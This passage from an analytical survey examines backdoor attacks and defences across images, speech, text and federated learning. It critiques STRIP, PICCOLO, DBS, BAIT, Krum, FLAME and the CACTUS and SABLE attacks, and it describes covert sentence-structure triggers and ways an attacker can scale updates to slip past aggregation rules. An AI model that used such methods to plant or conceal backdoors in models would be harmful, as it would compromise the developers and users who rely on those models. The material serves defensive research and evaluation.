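STRIP's recall was above 95% in only eight of the 36 runs, although Yu and colleagues summarise it as near perfect and often close to 100%. On images with normal data, STRIP detected 98.9% of the WaNet examples, 63.2% of those from BPP (an attack that reduces the number of colours), 55.0% of those from BadNets and 9.7% of those from SSBA. A sample-specific pattern like SSBA's may be lost when the image is mixed with another. On normal recordings, recall was between 38% and 62%.

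STRIP's recall looks best on text, at 98.8% for BadNets, but the published scores imply a precision of about 19%, so roughly four out of five flagged sentences were clean. STRIP must have flagged more than 40% of clean sentences to reach that recall.

Activation clustering did even worse, although the paper presents it as one of four defences with consistently promising results. For the simple attacks on images, sound and text, its recall was 45%, 32% and 46%, and its implied precision was between 9% and 10% each time. About 10% of the data were poisoned, so picking examples at random would have had about the same precision. The image result therefore carried over to sound and text, in that the defence failed on all three.

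This also weakens the paper's finding that noise helps defences. Average detection accuracy rose from 62.8% on normal data to 68.2% on data with wrong labels, a statistically significant increase. But with 10% of the data poisoned, a detector that never flags anything is right 90% of the time. Activation clustering's accuracy on BadNets images rose from 54% to 64% while its recall fell from 45% to 34%, so its accuracy improved mainly because it flagged fewer samples.

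Other parts of the set-up limit what the comparison can show about modality. ResNet-18's accuracy of about 77% on CIFAR-10 is low, since Koffas and colleagues reached 90% with the smaller ResNet-9. The data, network, number of classes and attacks all change together. Even BadNets, which appears in both the image and text experiments, uses a patch in one and an inserted word in the other, and these triggers have little in common. Running fine-pruning on an image transformer would show whether its collapse on text comes from the words or the architecture. Yu and colleagues attribute the collapse to missing batch-normalisation layers, which suggests that the architecture is the cause.

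### Rebuilding trigger reconstruction for words

Neural Cleanse has no result on text in BackdoorMBTI, but other researchers have redesigned its idea for language models. Embeddings can be searched because they are continuous, but according to *LMSanitator* (2023), such a search usually either doesn't converge or ends at a point that corresponds to no word.

Two methods, PICCOLO and DBS, search over mixtures of words instead. They represent an unknown trigger word as

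$$e = \sum_{i=1}^{|V|} p_i\, v_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

where v_i is the embedding of word i in the vocabulary V, and the weights p_i add up to 1. Gradient descent can adjust the scores z_i smoothly. If one weight reaches 1 and the others 0, the mixture is a real word. For BERT, the vocabulary has 30,522 entries, so each unknown position in the trigger has that many weights.

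DBS turns mixtures of words into real words by changing the temperature τ. With three words that score 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives them weights of 67%, 24% and 9%, which is still a mixture. A temperature of 0.2 gives the top word more than 99%. Starting with a low temperature doesn't work well, because the search gets stuck on whichever word looks best early on. DBS instead lowers the temperature gradually, narrowing the search around the most promising words. According to the developers' own account, which Reese and colleagues include, DBS beat four earlier methods on 1,584 models from the TrojAI competition and 120 others. Using the reconstructed triggers to retrain the models cut the ASR from 98.7% to 5.8%.

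PICCOLO searches for whole words rather than the fragments into which language models split them, as *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) notes. First it has to replace the step that splits words into fragments with a series of matrix multiplications, so that gradients can pass through it. It also gives up on finding the exact trigger. The search only yields a list of likely trigger words, and PICCOLO then tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to the presence of any one of them. In its developers' tests on 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored, it reached an AUC of around 0.9. (The AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

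*CSO-LLM* (2026) reports trigger-recovery tests on several versions of the language models Qwen3 and Flan-T5, in which PICCOLO never scored above 6 out of 30. Those scores are poor, but PICCOLO's second step means it can in principle detect a backdoor without recovering the trigger. The tests left out one trigger, the string "mb", because it is not in PICCOLO's word list and PICCOLO could not have found it. Image defences don't have this limit, because a search over pixels can reach any patch.

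Researchers disagree about whether PICCOLO can detect triggers that aren't words, such as a particular sentence structure or writing style. Its developers list these among the attacks it detects with an AUC of about 0.9. *CLIBE* (2024) argues that PICCOLO's success against the sentence-structure attack depends heavily on which clean sentences the defender uses, because a fixed phrase can substitute for the structure only on some of them, and a random sample is unlikely to be suitable. In style-based attacks, the poisoned sentences don't even share frequent phrases, so a word search would find nothing. This objection seems strong, since both methods are designed to look for specific words.

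Another gap concerns backdoors planted in a general language model before it is trained for a particular task. Such a backdoor has no target label yet. In *LMSanitator*'s experiments, PICCOLO's search barely converged on these backdoors.

### TrojAI's image and language rounds

TrojAI offers a larger test of whether an approach carries over, because some teams entered both image and language rounds. In each round, the evaluators scored them on a hidden set of models. Reese and colleagues list the AUC of three teams that used trigger reconstruction:

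| Team | Image classification, 2020 to 2022 | Language tasks, 2021 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Purdue | 0.90 to 0.92 (4 rounds) | 0.92 to 0.94 (5 rounds) |
| SRI | 0.86 to 0.93 (4 rounds) | 0.85 (1 round) |
| Indiana University Bloomington | 0.61 to 0.71 (3 rounds) | 0.75 to 0.95 (5 rounds) |

Purdue's figures are almost the same for both kinds of data, and Indiana's are better on language. From this table alone, a reader might conclude that trigger reconstruction carries over very well.

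However, the teams used different detectors for different domains. Purdue and its partners built K-Arm for images, PICCOLO and DBS for language, and other tools for later rounds. The general approach was still to search for a trigger, but the search method had to change, and Reese and colleagues conclude that "altering domains required significant work from the teams". They write that a technique that works for images often fails for language because both the data and the models are different. The table covers only the rounds in which the approach gave acceptable results, a little more than half of the total, so it leaves out some failures.

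Even among image models, several detectors that did well in their own round did poorly in others. The evaluators took the detectors submitted to three image rounds between August 2020 and February 2021 and ran each on the models from the other two rounds. One team's December submissions, for example, generalised poorly to both the August and February models. Purdue's submissions generalised better over time, and some of the later ones also worked on older rounds. The evaluators could not test the image detectors on language models because each detector accepts only the type of model it was built for.

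Changing the task can matter as much as changing the data. In 2022, the TrojAI competition moved from image classification to object detection, so a backdoor scanner had to check many possible bounding boxes as well as many classes. Existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse needed about 50 hours per model, but the competition allowed ten minutes. Purdue's team wrote ODSCAN, which reached an average detection accuracy of 0.94 in the team's own tests, compared with 0.61 for adapted image scanners.

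The same thing happened when TrojAI moved from text classifiers to large language models that write whole answers, where the attacker's target is a sentence instead of a label. Purdue's team tested five existing search methods, including its own DBS, and their average AUC was only 0.61. The replacement, BAIT, searches for the attacker's answer instead of the trigger. It tries each word fragment in the vocabulary as the first piece of that answer, appends it to a set of harmless prompts, and checks whether the model continues them all in the same way with unusually high probability. This works because a backdoored model has learned its target sentence so firmly that it often produces the rest when given the first piece. BAIT's average AUC was 0.98 across 125 models, and it scored a perfect 1.00 in the competition.

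Those perfect scores came from tests on strong backdoors, because the language-model round included only triggers that worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later collected 12 models with weaker backdoors and used them to test the four best detectors, which had all scored 1.00 before. Results varied widely, and the worst detector did roughly no better than guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, by contrast, weaker backdoors typically lowered detectors' AUC by less than 0.05.

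A detector that examines only a model's weights avoids the problem of data types because it never sees an input, whether picture or sentence. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* includes such a detector, which describes each layer by the minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation of its weights. To learn which values are suspicious, it needed 100 example models, half of them poisoned. A new architecture would presumably require a new set of examples. According to Reese and colleagues, weight analysis worked best on small models for which such reference sets existed, and was much less effective on large and complex ones.

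## Federated learning experiments on more than one kind of data

The defences in the last section inspect inputs, training data or a finished model, but a federated-learning server usually has only the clients' updates. Each update is a long list of numbers, whether the client trained on photographs, tweets or recordings, so the same aggregation rule can run on any kind of data without a redesign. Few experiments test whether its results also carry over, and results differ widely even between two image datasets.

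### How the rules handle an unusual update

Under FedAvg, one extreme update can move the shared model a long way. Suppose five clients send the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 5.0 for the same weight. Their average is 1.16, although four of the five values are at most 0.3. The best-known robust rules work as follows:

- With Median, the server takes the middle value for each weight, here 0.2.
- With Trimmed Mean, it averages only the middle values, which gives 0.23.
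- With Krum, it compares whole updates and keeps only the one that lies closest to its neighbours. Multi-Krum keeps several such updates and averages them.
- With FLAME, it groups the updates by similarity and discards those outside the main group. It then shrinks unusually large updates and adds a little random noise.

Krum's score for an update u_i is

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2$$

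where N_i contains the n − f − 2 updates nearest to u_i, n is the number of updates, and f is the number of malicious ones that the server expects. The server keeps the update with the lowest score.

These rules assume that honest updates resemble each other and malicious ones stand out. This assumption can fail when clients' data vary a lot, and Khan and colleagues think this happened with FLDetector on FEMNIST. It can also fail when several attackers train on the same false task, because their updates may be closer together than the honest ones, and Krum can then pick an attacker's update.

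### Artificial and natural splits of the data

To divide CIFAR-10 among invented clients, most researchers use a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random shares that add up to 1. For each class, they draw one share per client and hand out the images accordingly. A parameter α controls how uneven the shares are. With K clients, the average share is 1/K and its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\frac{1}{K}\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)}{K\alpha + 1}}$$

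With ten clients, each gets 10% of a class on average. The standard deviation of that share is about 1 percentage point at α = 100, 12 points at α = 0.5 and 21 points at α = 0.1. At α = 0.1, a few clients hold most of the dog images and many have almost none. Dao and colleagues found published backdoor experiments with α set to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, so papers that all use a "non-IID" CIFAR-10 may have tested quite different conditions.

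A natural split gives each client one person's data. FEMNIST groups handwritten characters by writer, and the Reddit and Sentiment140 datasets group posts and tweets by user. These clients differ in more than their mix of classes, since two people can write the same digit differently. Chen and colleagues note that client data can differ in labels, features, quality and quantity. A Dirichlet split by class mainly reproduces differences in labels, because every client's dog pictures come from the same pool.

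The effect of the split is therefore easy to confuse with the effect of the data. BackFed, for example, uses a Dirichlet split for CIFAR-10 but natural splits for FEMNIST and both text datasets.

### Two image datasets, two sets of winners

In a 2025 preprint, Dao and colleagues tested five attacks against eight aggregation rules on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST. Attackers controlled 10% of the clients, and the server selected clients at random. Each malicious client poisoned 20 of the 64 examples in each training batch. Each attack started after the model had converged and lasted 300 rounds.

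Two of the attacks use an ordinary patch. In the fixed-patch attack, every attacker trains with the whole patch, while in the distributed attack each trains with only a piece of it. The edge-case attack uses rare inputs with false labels instead of a patch. A3FL and IBA compute a trigger that works well against the current shared model.

The table gives the average ASR over the last 30 rounds of the attack, with CIFAR-10 first and FEMNIST second.

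| Rule | Fixed patch | Distributed patch | Edge-case | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.2%, 65.2% | 37.8%, 0.2% | 46.6%, 91.6% | 96.9%, 60.1% | 100%, 97.6% |
| Median | 59.5%, 26.4% | 16.2%, 0.2% | 50.7%, 88.5% | 98.9%, 53.7% | 100%, 99.8% |
| Trimmed Mean | 82.6%, 85.6% | 42.3%, 0.1% | 57.3%, 93.0% | 100%, 86.2% | 100%, 99.9% |
| Krum | 5.1%, 0.2% | 1.8%, 0.1% | 32.5%, 96.5% | 31.9%, 3.4% | 100%, 100% |

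Under FedAvg, the distributed attack had some success on CIFAR-10 and none on FEMNIST. The edge-case attack was twice as successful on FEMNIST as on CIFAR-10, but A3FL was much more successful on CIFAR-10 than on FEMNIST. Dao and colleagues think A3FL does worse on FEMNIST because small greyscale images leave less room for optimising a trigger.

Under Krum, the edge-case attack succeeded 32.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 96.5% on FEMNIST. Dao and colleagues call Krum reliable against attacks that last many rounds, which doesn't fit the FEMNIST result or IBA's 100% on both datasets. They don't explain why the edge-case attack did so much better on FEMNIST. The attacker's update may not stand out there because an odd handwritten character looks much like the work of an unusual but honest writer.

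Their tests of detectors, which try to flag malicious updates before the server combines the rest, also gave different results on different datasets. A version of Multi-Krum that was given the number of malicious updates to expect caught 83.5% of them in the edge-case attack on CIFAR-10, but only 2.1% on FEMNIST.

The ranking of detectors also reversed between CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST. Against the fixed patch on CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum caught 83% of malicious updates, FLAME 12% and DeepSight 10%. On FEMNIST, DeepSight, which checks each update for signs of a well-trained backdoor, caught 94%, FLAME 69% and Multi-Krum 26%. FLAME did worse than chance on CIFAR-10. Only 4% of the updates it flagged were malicious, compared with about 15% if updates had been flagged at random in the same rounds.

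These differences come from more than the images. The CIFAR-10 runs used a ResNet-18 network and 100 clients, with ten in each round. The FEMNIST runs used LeNet, a much smaller network, and 3,550 clients, with 30 in each round. The data split, number of classes and patch size also differed.

The timing of an attack can matter just as much on a single dataset. In another test, all the attackers took part in the same round and enlarged their updates, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attacker did. On CIFAR-10, this raised the fixed patch's ASR against Krum to 75.8%, from 5.1% in the longer attack, but lowered it against Trimmed Mean from 82.6% to 0.8%. Trimmed Mean removes the enlarged values because they stand out at each weight, while Krum selects one of the enlarged updates because they lie close to each other. On the handwritten characters, both rules kept the ASR below 1%.

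The distributed attack also depends on timing. Dao and colleagues found it weaker than a fixed patch with the same number of pixels when the server picked clients at random, but more successful when all the attackers took part in the same rounds, as the attack's designers had assumed.

Two of the benchmark's other results need care. IBA's trigger had an ASR of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before the attackers had poisoned anything, so its final 100% overstates what the poisoning added. And a rule called RLR, which reverses the update for weights on which too few clients agree, held most attacks on FEMNIST below 1%. But a model trained under RLR without any attack was only 27.9% accurate, compared with 74.8% under FedAvg. (The preprint lists these accuracies under FEMNIST, but the 10.2% for another rule, FoolsGold, looks more like guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes than among FEMNIST's 62.)

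### Errors in published attack code

Some of the differences between papers come from mistakes in their software. Dao and colleagues found that most of the attacks they examined add the trigger after preprocessing, although a real attacker has to add it to the original input. For images, preprocessing often means subtracting an average colour value and dividing by the standard deviation:

$$x' = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

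Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and are normalized with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, so a white pixel becomes 2. If the code writes a trigger value of 3 directly into the preprocessed image, it corresponds to an original pixel value of 1.25, which no camera or image file can produce. The experiment then measures the ASR of a trigger that nobody could use. The same mistake could be worse for sound, because the model may receive MFCCs instead of the waveform, and a change that is easy to make to the MFCCs may not match any recording.

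Dao and colleagues also report that A3FL's official code lets triggered inputs range from −2 to 2, while valid inputs lie between 0 and 1, and that the attack became considerably weaker when they corrected this. But that valid range assumes the code only rescales pixels. If the code also subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, values from about −2 to 2 are normal for CIFAR-10.

Other errors affect the evaluation. The code for Neurotoxin, an attack that hides the backdoor in weights that honest clients rarely change, uses the same data for poisoning and testing. It also tests only whether images of one class are labelled as one other class, while most papers include images from every class. The code for another attack, 3DFed, miscalculates distances in the DeepSight defence, which makes DeepSight much worse at catching malicious updates.

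In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, Dao and colleagues conclude that bugs in the official code of several attacks inflated the attacks' reported success. A team that adapts such code to another kind of data would probably copy the bug too, which could inflate the results on both kinds of data.

### BackFed's text experiments

Dao and colleagues also attacked two text models, with enlarged updates and no robust aggregation rule. One model predicts the next word in Reddit posts. The trigger was the beginning of a sentence about food, and the target was the sentence's last word. The other model classifies tweets as positive or negative, and a fixed sentence at the start of a tweet was meant to make the model label it positive.

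In both cases, the ASR stayed above 95% during 200 rounds of attack and for another 200 rounds after the attack ended. These rates are not directly comparable with the 58% and 65% for a fixed patch on the image datasets, because the text attackers poisoned all of their examples, not 20 in 64, and enlarged their updates. The closest image result is the fixed patch with enlarged updates under FedAvg, which reached 99.4% on CIFAR-10 and 87.6% on the handwritten characters. The text ASR is either between these two rates or slightly above both.

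The tweet model was only 72.7% accurate before the attack. If it misclassified positive and negative tweets at the same rate, it already labeled about 27% of negative tweets positive without any trigger. The experiments also don't show whether Krum or Trimmed Mean protects a text model. Dao and colleagues list time series among the kinds of data that BackFed doesn't cover.

### Six attacks on four kinds of data

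Feng and Stiller ran the broadest experiment, testing six attacks against nine rules on speech, text, device measurements and faces. In their serverless networks, each computer, or node, combines its own model with those of its neighbours. In the main test, ten nodes, three of them malicious, were all connected to each other and had evenly mixed data. Training lasted 20 rounds, and Feng and Stiller measured the ASR on the honest nodes.

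All ten nodes are connected to each other, so they all receive the same models. Under plain averaging, each node should compute roughly what a central server would, so the lack of a server matters less here than it might seem.

The attacks use the semantic triggers described earlier. A cough is meant to make the model answer with the spoken word "stop", a mention of a source or of evidence with the Russian point of view, a shift of five measurements towards normal values with normal device behaviour, and sunglasses with black hair. The table shows each attack's average ASR over the nine rules. CACTUS is Feng and Stiller's own attack, SABLE is Herath and colleagues' attack, and LP-Attack and Batman are other recent attacks designed for federated learning.

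| Attack | Speech | Text | Device data | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.4% | 75.6% | 23.2% | 5.6% |
| SABLE | 0.4% | 66.0% | 16.1% | 4.9% |
| LP-Attack | 1.8% | 44.5% | 8.5% | 14.2% |
| Neurotoxin | 0.2% | 26.9% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| Batman | 1.6% | 76.1% | 22.3% | 6.4% |
| CACTUS | 51.2% | 71.1% | 25.7% | 20.3% |

CACTUS came first on three kinds of data and third on text. BadNets nearly tied for first on text but had almost no effect on speech or faces. LP-Attack did better than BadNets on faces but much worse on text and device data.

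Small gaps in the text column could be due to chance. Under seven of the nine rules, every text score is a whole multiple of 1/238, so the test set probably contained only 238 triggered headlines. A score of 75% on 238 headlines has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between BadNets and CACTUS.

BadNets' 1.4% on speech is surprisingly low, since Koffas and colleagues' dirty-label attack on a speech network worked almost every time with 100 poisoned recordings. A cough varies more than a fixed tone, and averaging with seven honest nodes weakens the backdoor. The labels may be another reason. CACTUS keeps them correct, but Feng and Stiller don't say whether their BadNets baseline changed them. If it left them correct, the result would match Koffas and colleagues' plain clean-label attack, which also failed on speech.

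### What the averages hide

The 51.2% average for CACTUS on speech is not close to its result under any single rule:

| Rule | Speech | Text | Device data | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 95.4% | 78.2% | 46.0% | 32.4% |
| Median | 87.5% | 78.2% | 36.4% | 45.8% |
| Trimmed Mean | 95.5% | 78.6% | 42.4% | 40.2% |
| Krum | 0.5% | 78.6% | 7.7% | 2.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.4% | 28.2% | 4.5% | 2.9% |
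| DnC | 2.0% | 65.1% | 28.6% | 18.6% |
| FLAME | 85.5% | 79.8% | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| FLTrust | 1.5% | 73.7% | 25.9% | 32.7% |
| Sentinel | 92.7% | 79.5% | 35.0% | 3.6% |

(DnC removes outliers along the direction in which updates vary most. FLTrust compares each update with one computed from trusted data. Sentinel is a filter for networks without a server.)

On speech, five rules left the attack's success rate above 85% and the other four held it to 2% or less. FLAME was among the best rules on faces and device data, but the attack still succeeded 85.5% of the time against it on speech. FLTrust stopped the attack on speech but not on faces. Krum kept the rate below 8% on everything except text, where it made no difference. The table in Feng and Stiller's paper supports their conclusion that defensive effectiveness "does not transfer uniformly across tasks".

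Multi-Krum's performance against CACTUS comes closest to carrying over, with the lowest or second-lowest figure in every column. But Multi-Krum didn't protect text against the other strong attacks. BadNets reached 80.3% and Batman 85.7%, both higher than under FedAvg.

Krum can even make an attack stronger. On face data, LP-Attack had an ASR of 3.5% under FedAvg and 72.2% under Krum. FedAvg dilutes a malicious model by averaging it with nine others, but a node that uses Krum adopts a single model unchanged, even if an attacker sent it.

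An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can also adapt to it. Feng and Stiller had each malicious node estimate the size of an honest update from two clean batches and shrink its own update to at most 1.25 times that size. On speech, this raised CACTUS's attack success rate under Krum from 0.5% to 34.1%. Under every other rule the rate fell to 0.7% or lower, so the change helps only an attacker who is confident that the target uses Krum.

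### How much depends on the network and its size

Under FedAvg, CACTUS reached 95.4% on speech but 32.4% on faces, although both experiments used a ResNet-18. The type of network therefore can't explain the gap, but the number of classes, the trigger and the attack's settings differed between the two. Feng and Stiller weighted the attack's training objectives one way for speech and device data, another way for text and a third way for faces.

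The number of training pairs, each a clean example and its triggered copy, also varied. Feng and Stiller made 24,326 pairs for device data, 4,277 for faces, 3,111 for speech and 393 for text, then divided them among the nodes. If they divided them evenly, the three attackers on text had about 118 pairs in total. Text still had the highest average, so a shortage of pairs didn't limit the attack on the other data.

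When the network grew from ten nodes to 50, CACTUS's average attack success rate fell from 51.2% to 6.0% on speech but rose slightly on device data, from 25.7% to 30.1%. Feng and Stiller suggest that model size matters. The device model has about 15,000 weights, compared with about 11 million in a standard ResNet-18, and the nodes' copies of a large model may drift apart in ways that slow the backdoor's spread. A team that tested only device data could have concluded that adding nodes doesn't help the defender.

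Other conditions matter at least as much, although Feng and Stiller tested them only on speech. The average ASR was 1.1% with 10% malicious nodes and 81.6% with 50%. Connecting the nodes in a ring, where each has only two neighbours, lowered the ASR to 15.2%. A Dirichlet split with α = 0.1 lowered it to 11.3%, but accuracy on clean recordings also dropped from 96.3% to 64.7%, so the backdoor spread poorly partly because the model was learning poorly overall.

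The speech backdoor's ASR under FedAvg also depended on the length of training, rising from 3.7% after five rounds to 31.4% after ten, 81.6% after 15 and 95.4% after 20. If the experiment had stopped at ten rounds, the FedAvg figures for speech and faces might have looked much the same.

### How much of the text result is the backdoor

Feng and Stiller trained models without attackers for comparison but do not report how often the trigger alone led those models to predict the attacker's target label. Mentioning a source may itself suggest a point of view, so part of the 71.1% for CACTUS and the 75.6% for BadNets on text may come from the inserted words themselves.

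Neurotoxin, the weakest attack, gives a rough idea of how large that part could be. It almost completely failed on speech, where its average ASR was 0.2%. If it also failed on text, its 26.9% ASR there is roughly the combined effect of the added words and ordinary mistakes. Most of BadNets' 75.6% would then still come from the backdoor. This estimate assumes that Feng and Stiller used the same trigger for every attack, which they imply but don't state, and that Neurotoxin's training didn't change how the model responds to those words.

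By the same reasoning, a cough, sunglasses or a shift in device measurements has little effect without a backdoor, since Neurotoxin scored below 5% with each. CACTUS's 95.4% on speech under FedAvg is therefore better evidence of a planted backdoor than any of the text figures, even though speech has the lower average.

Feng and Stiller report clean accuracy for speech but not for the other three kinds of data. For those three, readers can't tell how many of the triggered inputs a model trained without the attack would also have misclassified.

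### SABLE on faces and on speech

SABLE averaged 0.4% on speech, which might mean that an attack designed for images fails on sound. Herath and colleagues, who designed SABLE, tested it only on images and named audio and language as future work. In their experiments, a central server trained a model with eight clients, two of them malicious, and every client took part in every round.

One task was to recognise hair colour in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. The trigger was sunglasses, and the target was black hair. Herath and colleagues used an image-editing model to add the sunglasses and discarded unconvincing pictures by hand. Each malicious client had 300 edited photographs and their originals. The other task used GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. The trigger was a small blue cap above a stop sign, and the target was one of the priority signs.

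A malicious client minimises

$$L_{\text{class}} + a \max\left(0,\; \delta - \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert^2\right) + \frac{b}{m} \lVert \theta - \theta_{\text{shared}} \rVert^2$$

Here x is a clean photograph, x' is the same photograph with the trigger, and φ is the model's internal representation. The client trains m weights, whose values are θ in the client's model and θ_shared in the shared model. The settings a and b control how much the last two terms count.

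The classification loss trains the model to assign the correct label to clean photographs and the attacker's label to triggered ones. The separation term pushes the two representations apart until their squared distance reaches δ, so that the model learns to detect the sunglasses. The last term keeps the update small, which makes it harder for the server to filter out. SABLE also largely avoids changing the weights that matter most for clean images.

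| Rule | Faces, ResNet-18 | Faces, VGG-16 | Traffic signs, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 81.3% | 91.7% | 100% |
| Trimmed Mean | 86.5% | 83.6% | 99.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 84.5% | 94.5% | 98.4% |
| FLAME | 59.8% | 80.2% | 99.4% |
| FilterFL | 87.8% | 78.1% | 90.0% |

FilterFL is a newer defence that tries to isolate the backdoor content of an update. FLAME reduced the attack's success on faces but had almost no effect on traffic signs, so it is another defence whose results on one image dataset didn't carry over to another.

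Feng and Stiller used the same face dataset, the same hair-colour task, the same type of trigger and the same type of network. Their results for SABLE were nevertheless very different:

| Rule | Herath and colleagues | Feng and Stiller |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 81.3% | 4.3% |
| Trimmed Mean | 86.5% | 4.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 84.5% | 2.9% |
| FLAME | 59.8% | 4.2% |

With four hair colours and the 86% clean accuracy that Herath and colleagues got in training without an attack, accidental errors alone would give an attack success rate of about 4.7%. SABLE therefore seems to have planted no backdoor on faces in Feng and Stiller's tests. The switch to sound can't explain its failure on speech, because it had already failed on the kind of data it was designed for.

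Feng and Stiller's study differed from Herath and colleagues' in many ways and wasn't meant to replicate it. Feng and Stiller used no server, gave the nodes evenly mixed data and produced the sunglasses by a different method. Herath and colleagues relabelled the triggered photographs as black hair, while Feng and Stiller don't say how their SABLE baseline treated labels. A different team also implemented the attack, and implementation can change results considerably, as BackFed's code review shows. A useful speech test of SABLE would first reproduce a result near 81% on faces and only then switch to speech data.

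If one baseline performed far below its designers' results on faces, others may have too, and CACTUS's advantage over them may be smaller than it looks.

### Attacks under more realistic conditions

All ten of Feng and Stiller's nodes, including the three malicious ones, took part in every round. Chen and colleagues argue that this kind of set-up exaggerates the danger, because a real server picks a small random sample of clients. If the server picks ten of 100 clients, an attacker has to control about 70 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four malicious clients into a given round. The chance that a particular client is picked in five given rounds in a row is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

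Their own experiments use 100 clients, with ten taking part in each round, and make between 1% and 10% of the clients malicious. Even when 10% are malicious, only about 6% of rounds include three or more attackers. Some clients train for fewer steps or fail to upload their updates, as slow phones with poor connections would. The server uses FedAvg without a defence, as do most of the platforms they surveyed.

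One study tested images (CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST), text (AG News and IMDb) and tabular data (shopping records in Purchase100 and hospital records in Texas100). It reports the average and spread of the attack success rate over the last tenth of training, rather than the rate in the final round. An attack whose success rate alternates between 95% and 5% therefore gets an average of 50% with a large spread, whereas the final round alone could give either 95% or 5%.

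When data was spread evenly across clients and devices were reliable, several attacks almost always succeeded on many of the datasets. Under more realistic conditions, the results depended far more on the dataset. Several attacks still had high success rates on CIFAR-10 and both text datasets. On the hospital records, only the edge-case attack stayed consistently effective, while the distributed attack, Neurotoxin and the scaled-update attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues did much worse. On the shopping records, the distributed attack did well at one particular share of malicious clients, but the model's clean accuracy collapsed at that same share, which an operator would probably notice.

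More attackers didn't always make an attack stronger, and success rates on the image and table datasets often varied widely from round to round. The stronger attacks on text had high success rates and reduced accuracy only slightly, so they are the most worrying of these results for an operator. Most of the attacks in Feng and Stiller's experiment also worked best on text, but the inserted words may have inflated those figures. Chen and colleagues don't specify their triggers or target labels, so their text results could have the same problem.

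Their explanation for the gap between ideal and realistic conditions is also hard to check. They attribute the gap partly to random participation, but define the ideal conditions only by even data, equal devices and reliable connections. If they selected clients at random in both settings, participation can't explain the gap. The realistic setting is also fairly mild in one respect, because its Dirichlet split (α = 0.9) is more even than Dao and colleagues' (α = 0.5).

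Chen and colleagues argue that a practical attacker should never enlarge an update, because doing so damages the model's accuracy. Yet one of the four attacks they tested across data types, the one from Bagdasaryan and colleagues, works by enlarging updates, and they don't report the factor they used. They may have run a weaker version of the attack, which could partly explain its poor results on tabular data.

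Time limits could also matter. Dao and colleagues found that most backdoor attacks need so much extra training and computation that a server could stop them by enforcing a deadline. In one test by Herath and colleagues, a malicious client took 1.57 seconds per pass over its data and an honest one took 0.58 seconds. They note that an attacker can hide such a delay by using faster hardware. Hiding it would be easier when training on small images than when training a large language or speech model, which may strain a phone even without an attack. None of these studies measured the delay on data other than images and Reddit posts.

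## Attack studies made on text and language models

Most text triggers in the experiments so far followed the image pattern, in which the attacker adds the same or nearly the same thing to the input each time. Researchers who started from text found that a trigger doesn't have to be an addition, and that a backdoor can be hidden in a place that small image classifiers mostly lack.

### Words, sentences and sentence structure as triggers

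*Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) compared three kinds of trigger on film reviews (SST-2), offensive language (OLID) and news topics (AG's News). The first was a rare, meaningless string such as "cf", and the second was a fixed sentence such as "I watched this movie". The third was a grammatical structure, created by using paraphrasing software to make the text open with a subordinate clause. For example, "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure." The reworded sentences share this structure but no particular word, so to learn the trigger a network has to recognise the structure, or at least the kind of word that introduces it, such as "when" or "because".

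Annotators tried to identify which reviews a machine had changed in a mix of 40 altered and 160 untouched ones, as a test of how noticeable the triggers were. The table shows the results for SST-2, with BERT as the attacked model.

| Trigger | ASR | Annotators' F1 | Perplexity | Grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% | 72.5% | 302 | 5.3 |
| Fixed sentence | 100% | 86.8% | 249 | 4.0 |
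| Sentence structure | 98.2% | 9.9% | 187 | 3.9 |
| Untouched reviews | | | 224 | 3.5 |

The F1 score combines the share of altered reviews that the annotators caught with the share of flagged reviews that were altered. Flagging 40 reviews at random would score about 20%, so the annotators could not detect the structural trigger.

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. For a text of n words it is

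$$\text{PPL}(s) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

where p is the probability that the language model gives to each word after the ones before it. Lower values usually mean more fluent text. The reworded reviews score better than the untouched ones, but the comparison favours them. Qi and colleagues had used the language model GPT-2 to discard paraphrases with very high perplexity, and then used GPT-2 again to measure the ones that were left.

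None of these measures tests whether a review kept its meaning. In one published example, "interesting and fun" became "interesting and funny". In another, a film that doesn't take itself "so deadly seriously" became one that doesn't take itself seriously. A paraphrase that makes a negative review sound positive raises the same problem as an inserted "not".

The paper doesn't give a trigger-only rate, but another of its experiments allows a rough estimate. As a defence, Qi and colleagues used the same software to reword test reviews into a common structure, which lowered the accuracy of an unattacked BERT from 92.2% to 82.0%. If the trigger structure did the same damage, an unattacked model would label about 18% of the negative reviews positive, so most of the 98.2% would still come from the backdoor.

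The rarer a structure was in the clean reviews, the better it worked as a trigger. A structure that occurred in 32% of the reviews gave an ASR of 88.9%, compared with 96.9% for one that occurred in 0.01%. This fits the theory of Wang, Kundu and colleagues that the best triggers lie where clean data vary least, although the theory assumes that a trigger adds the same vector each time.

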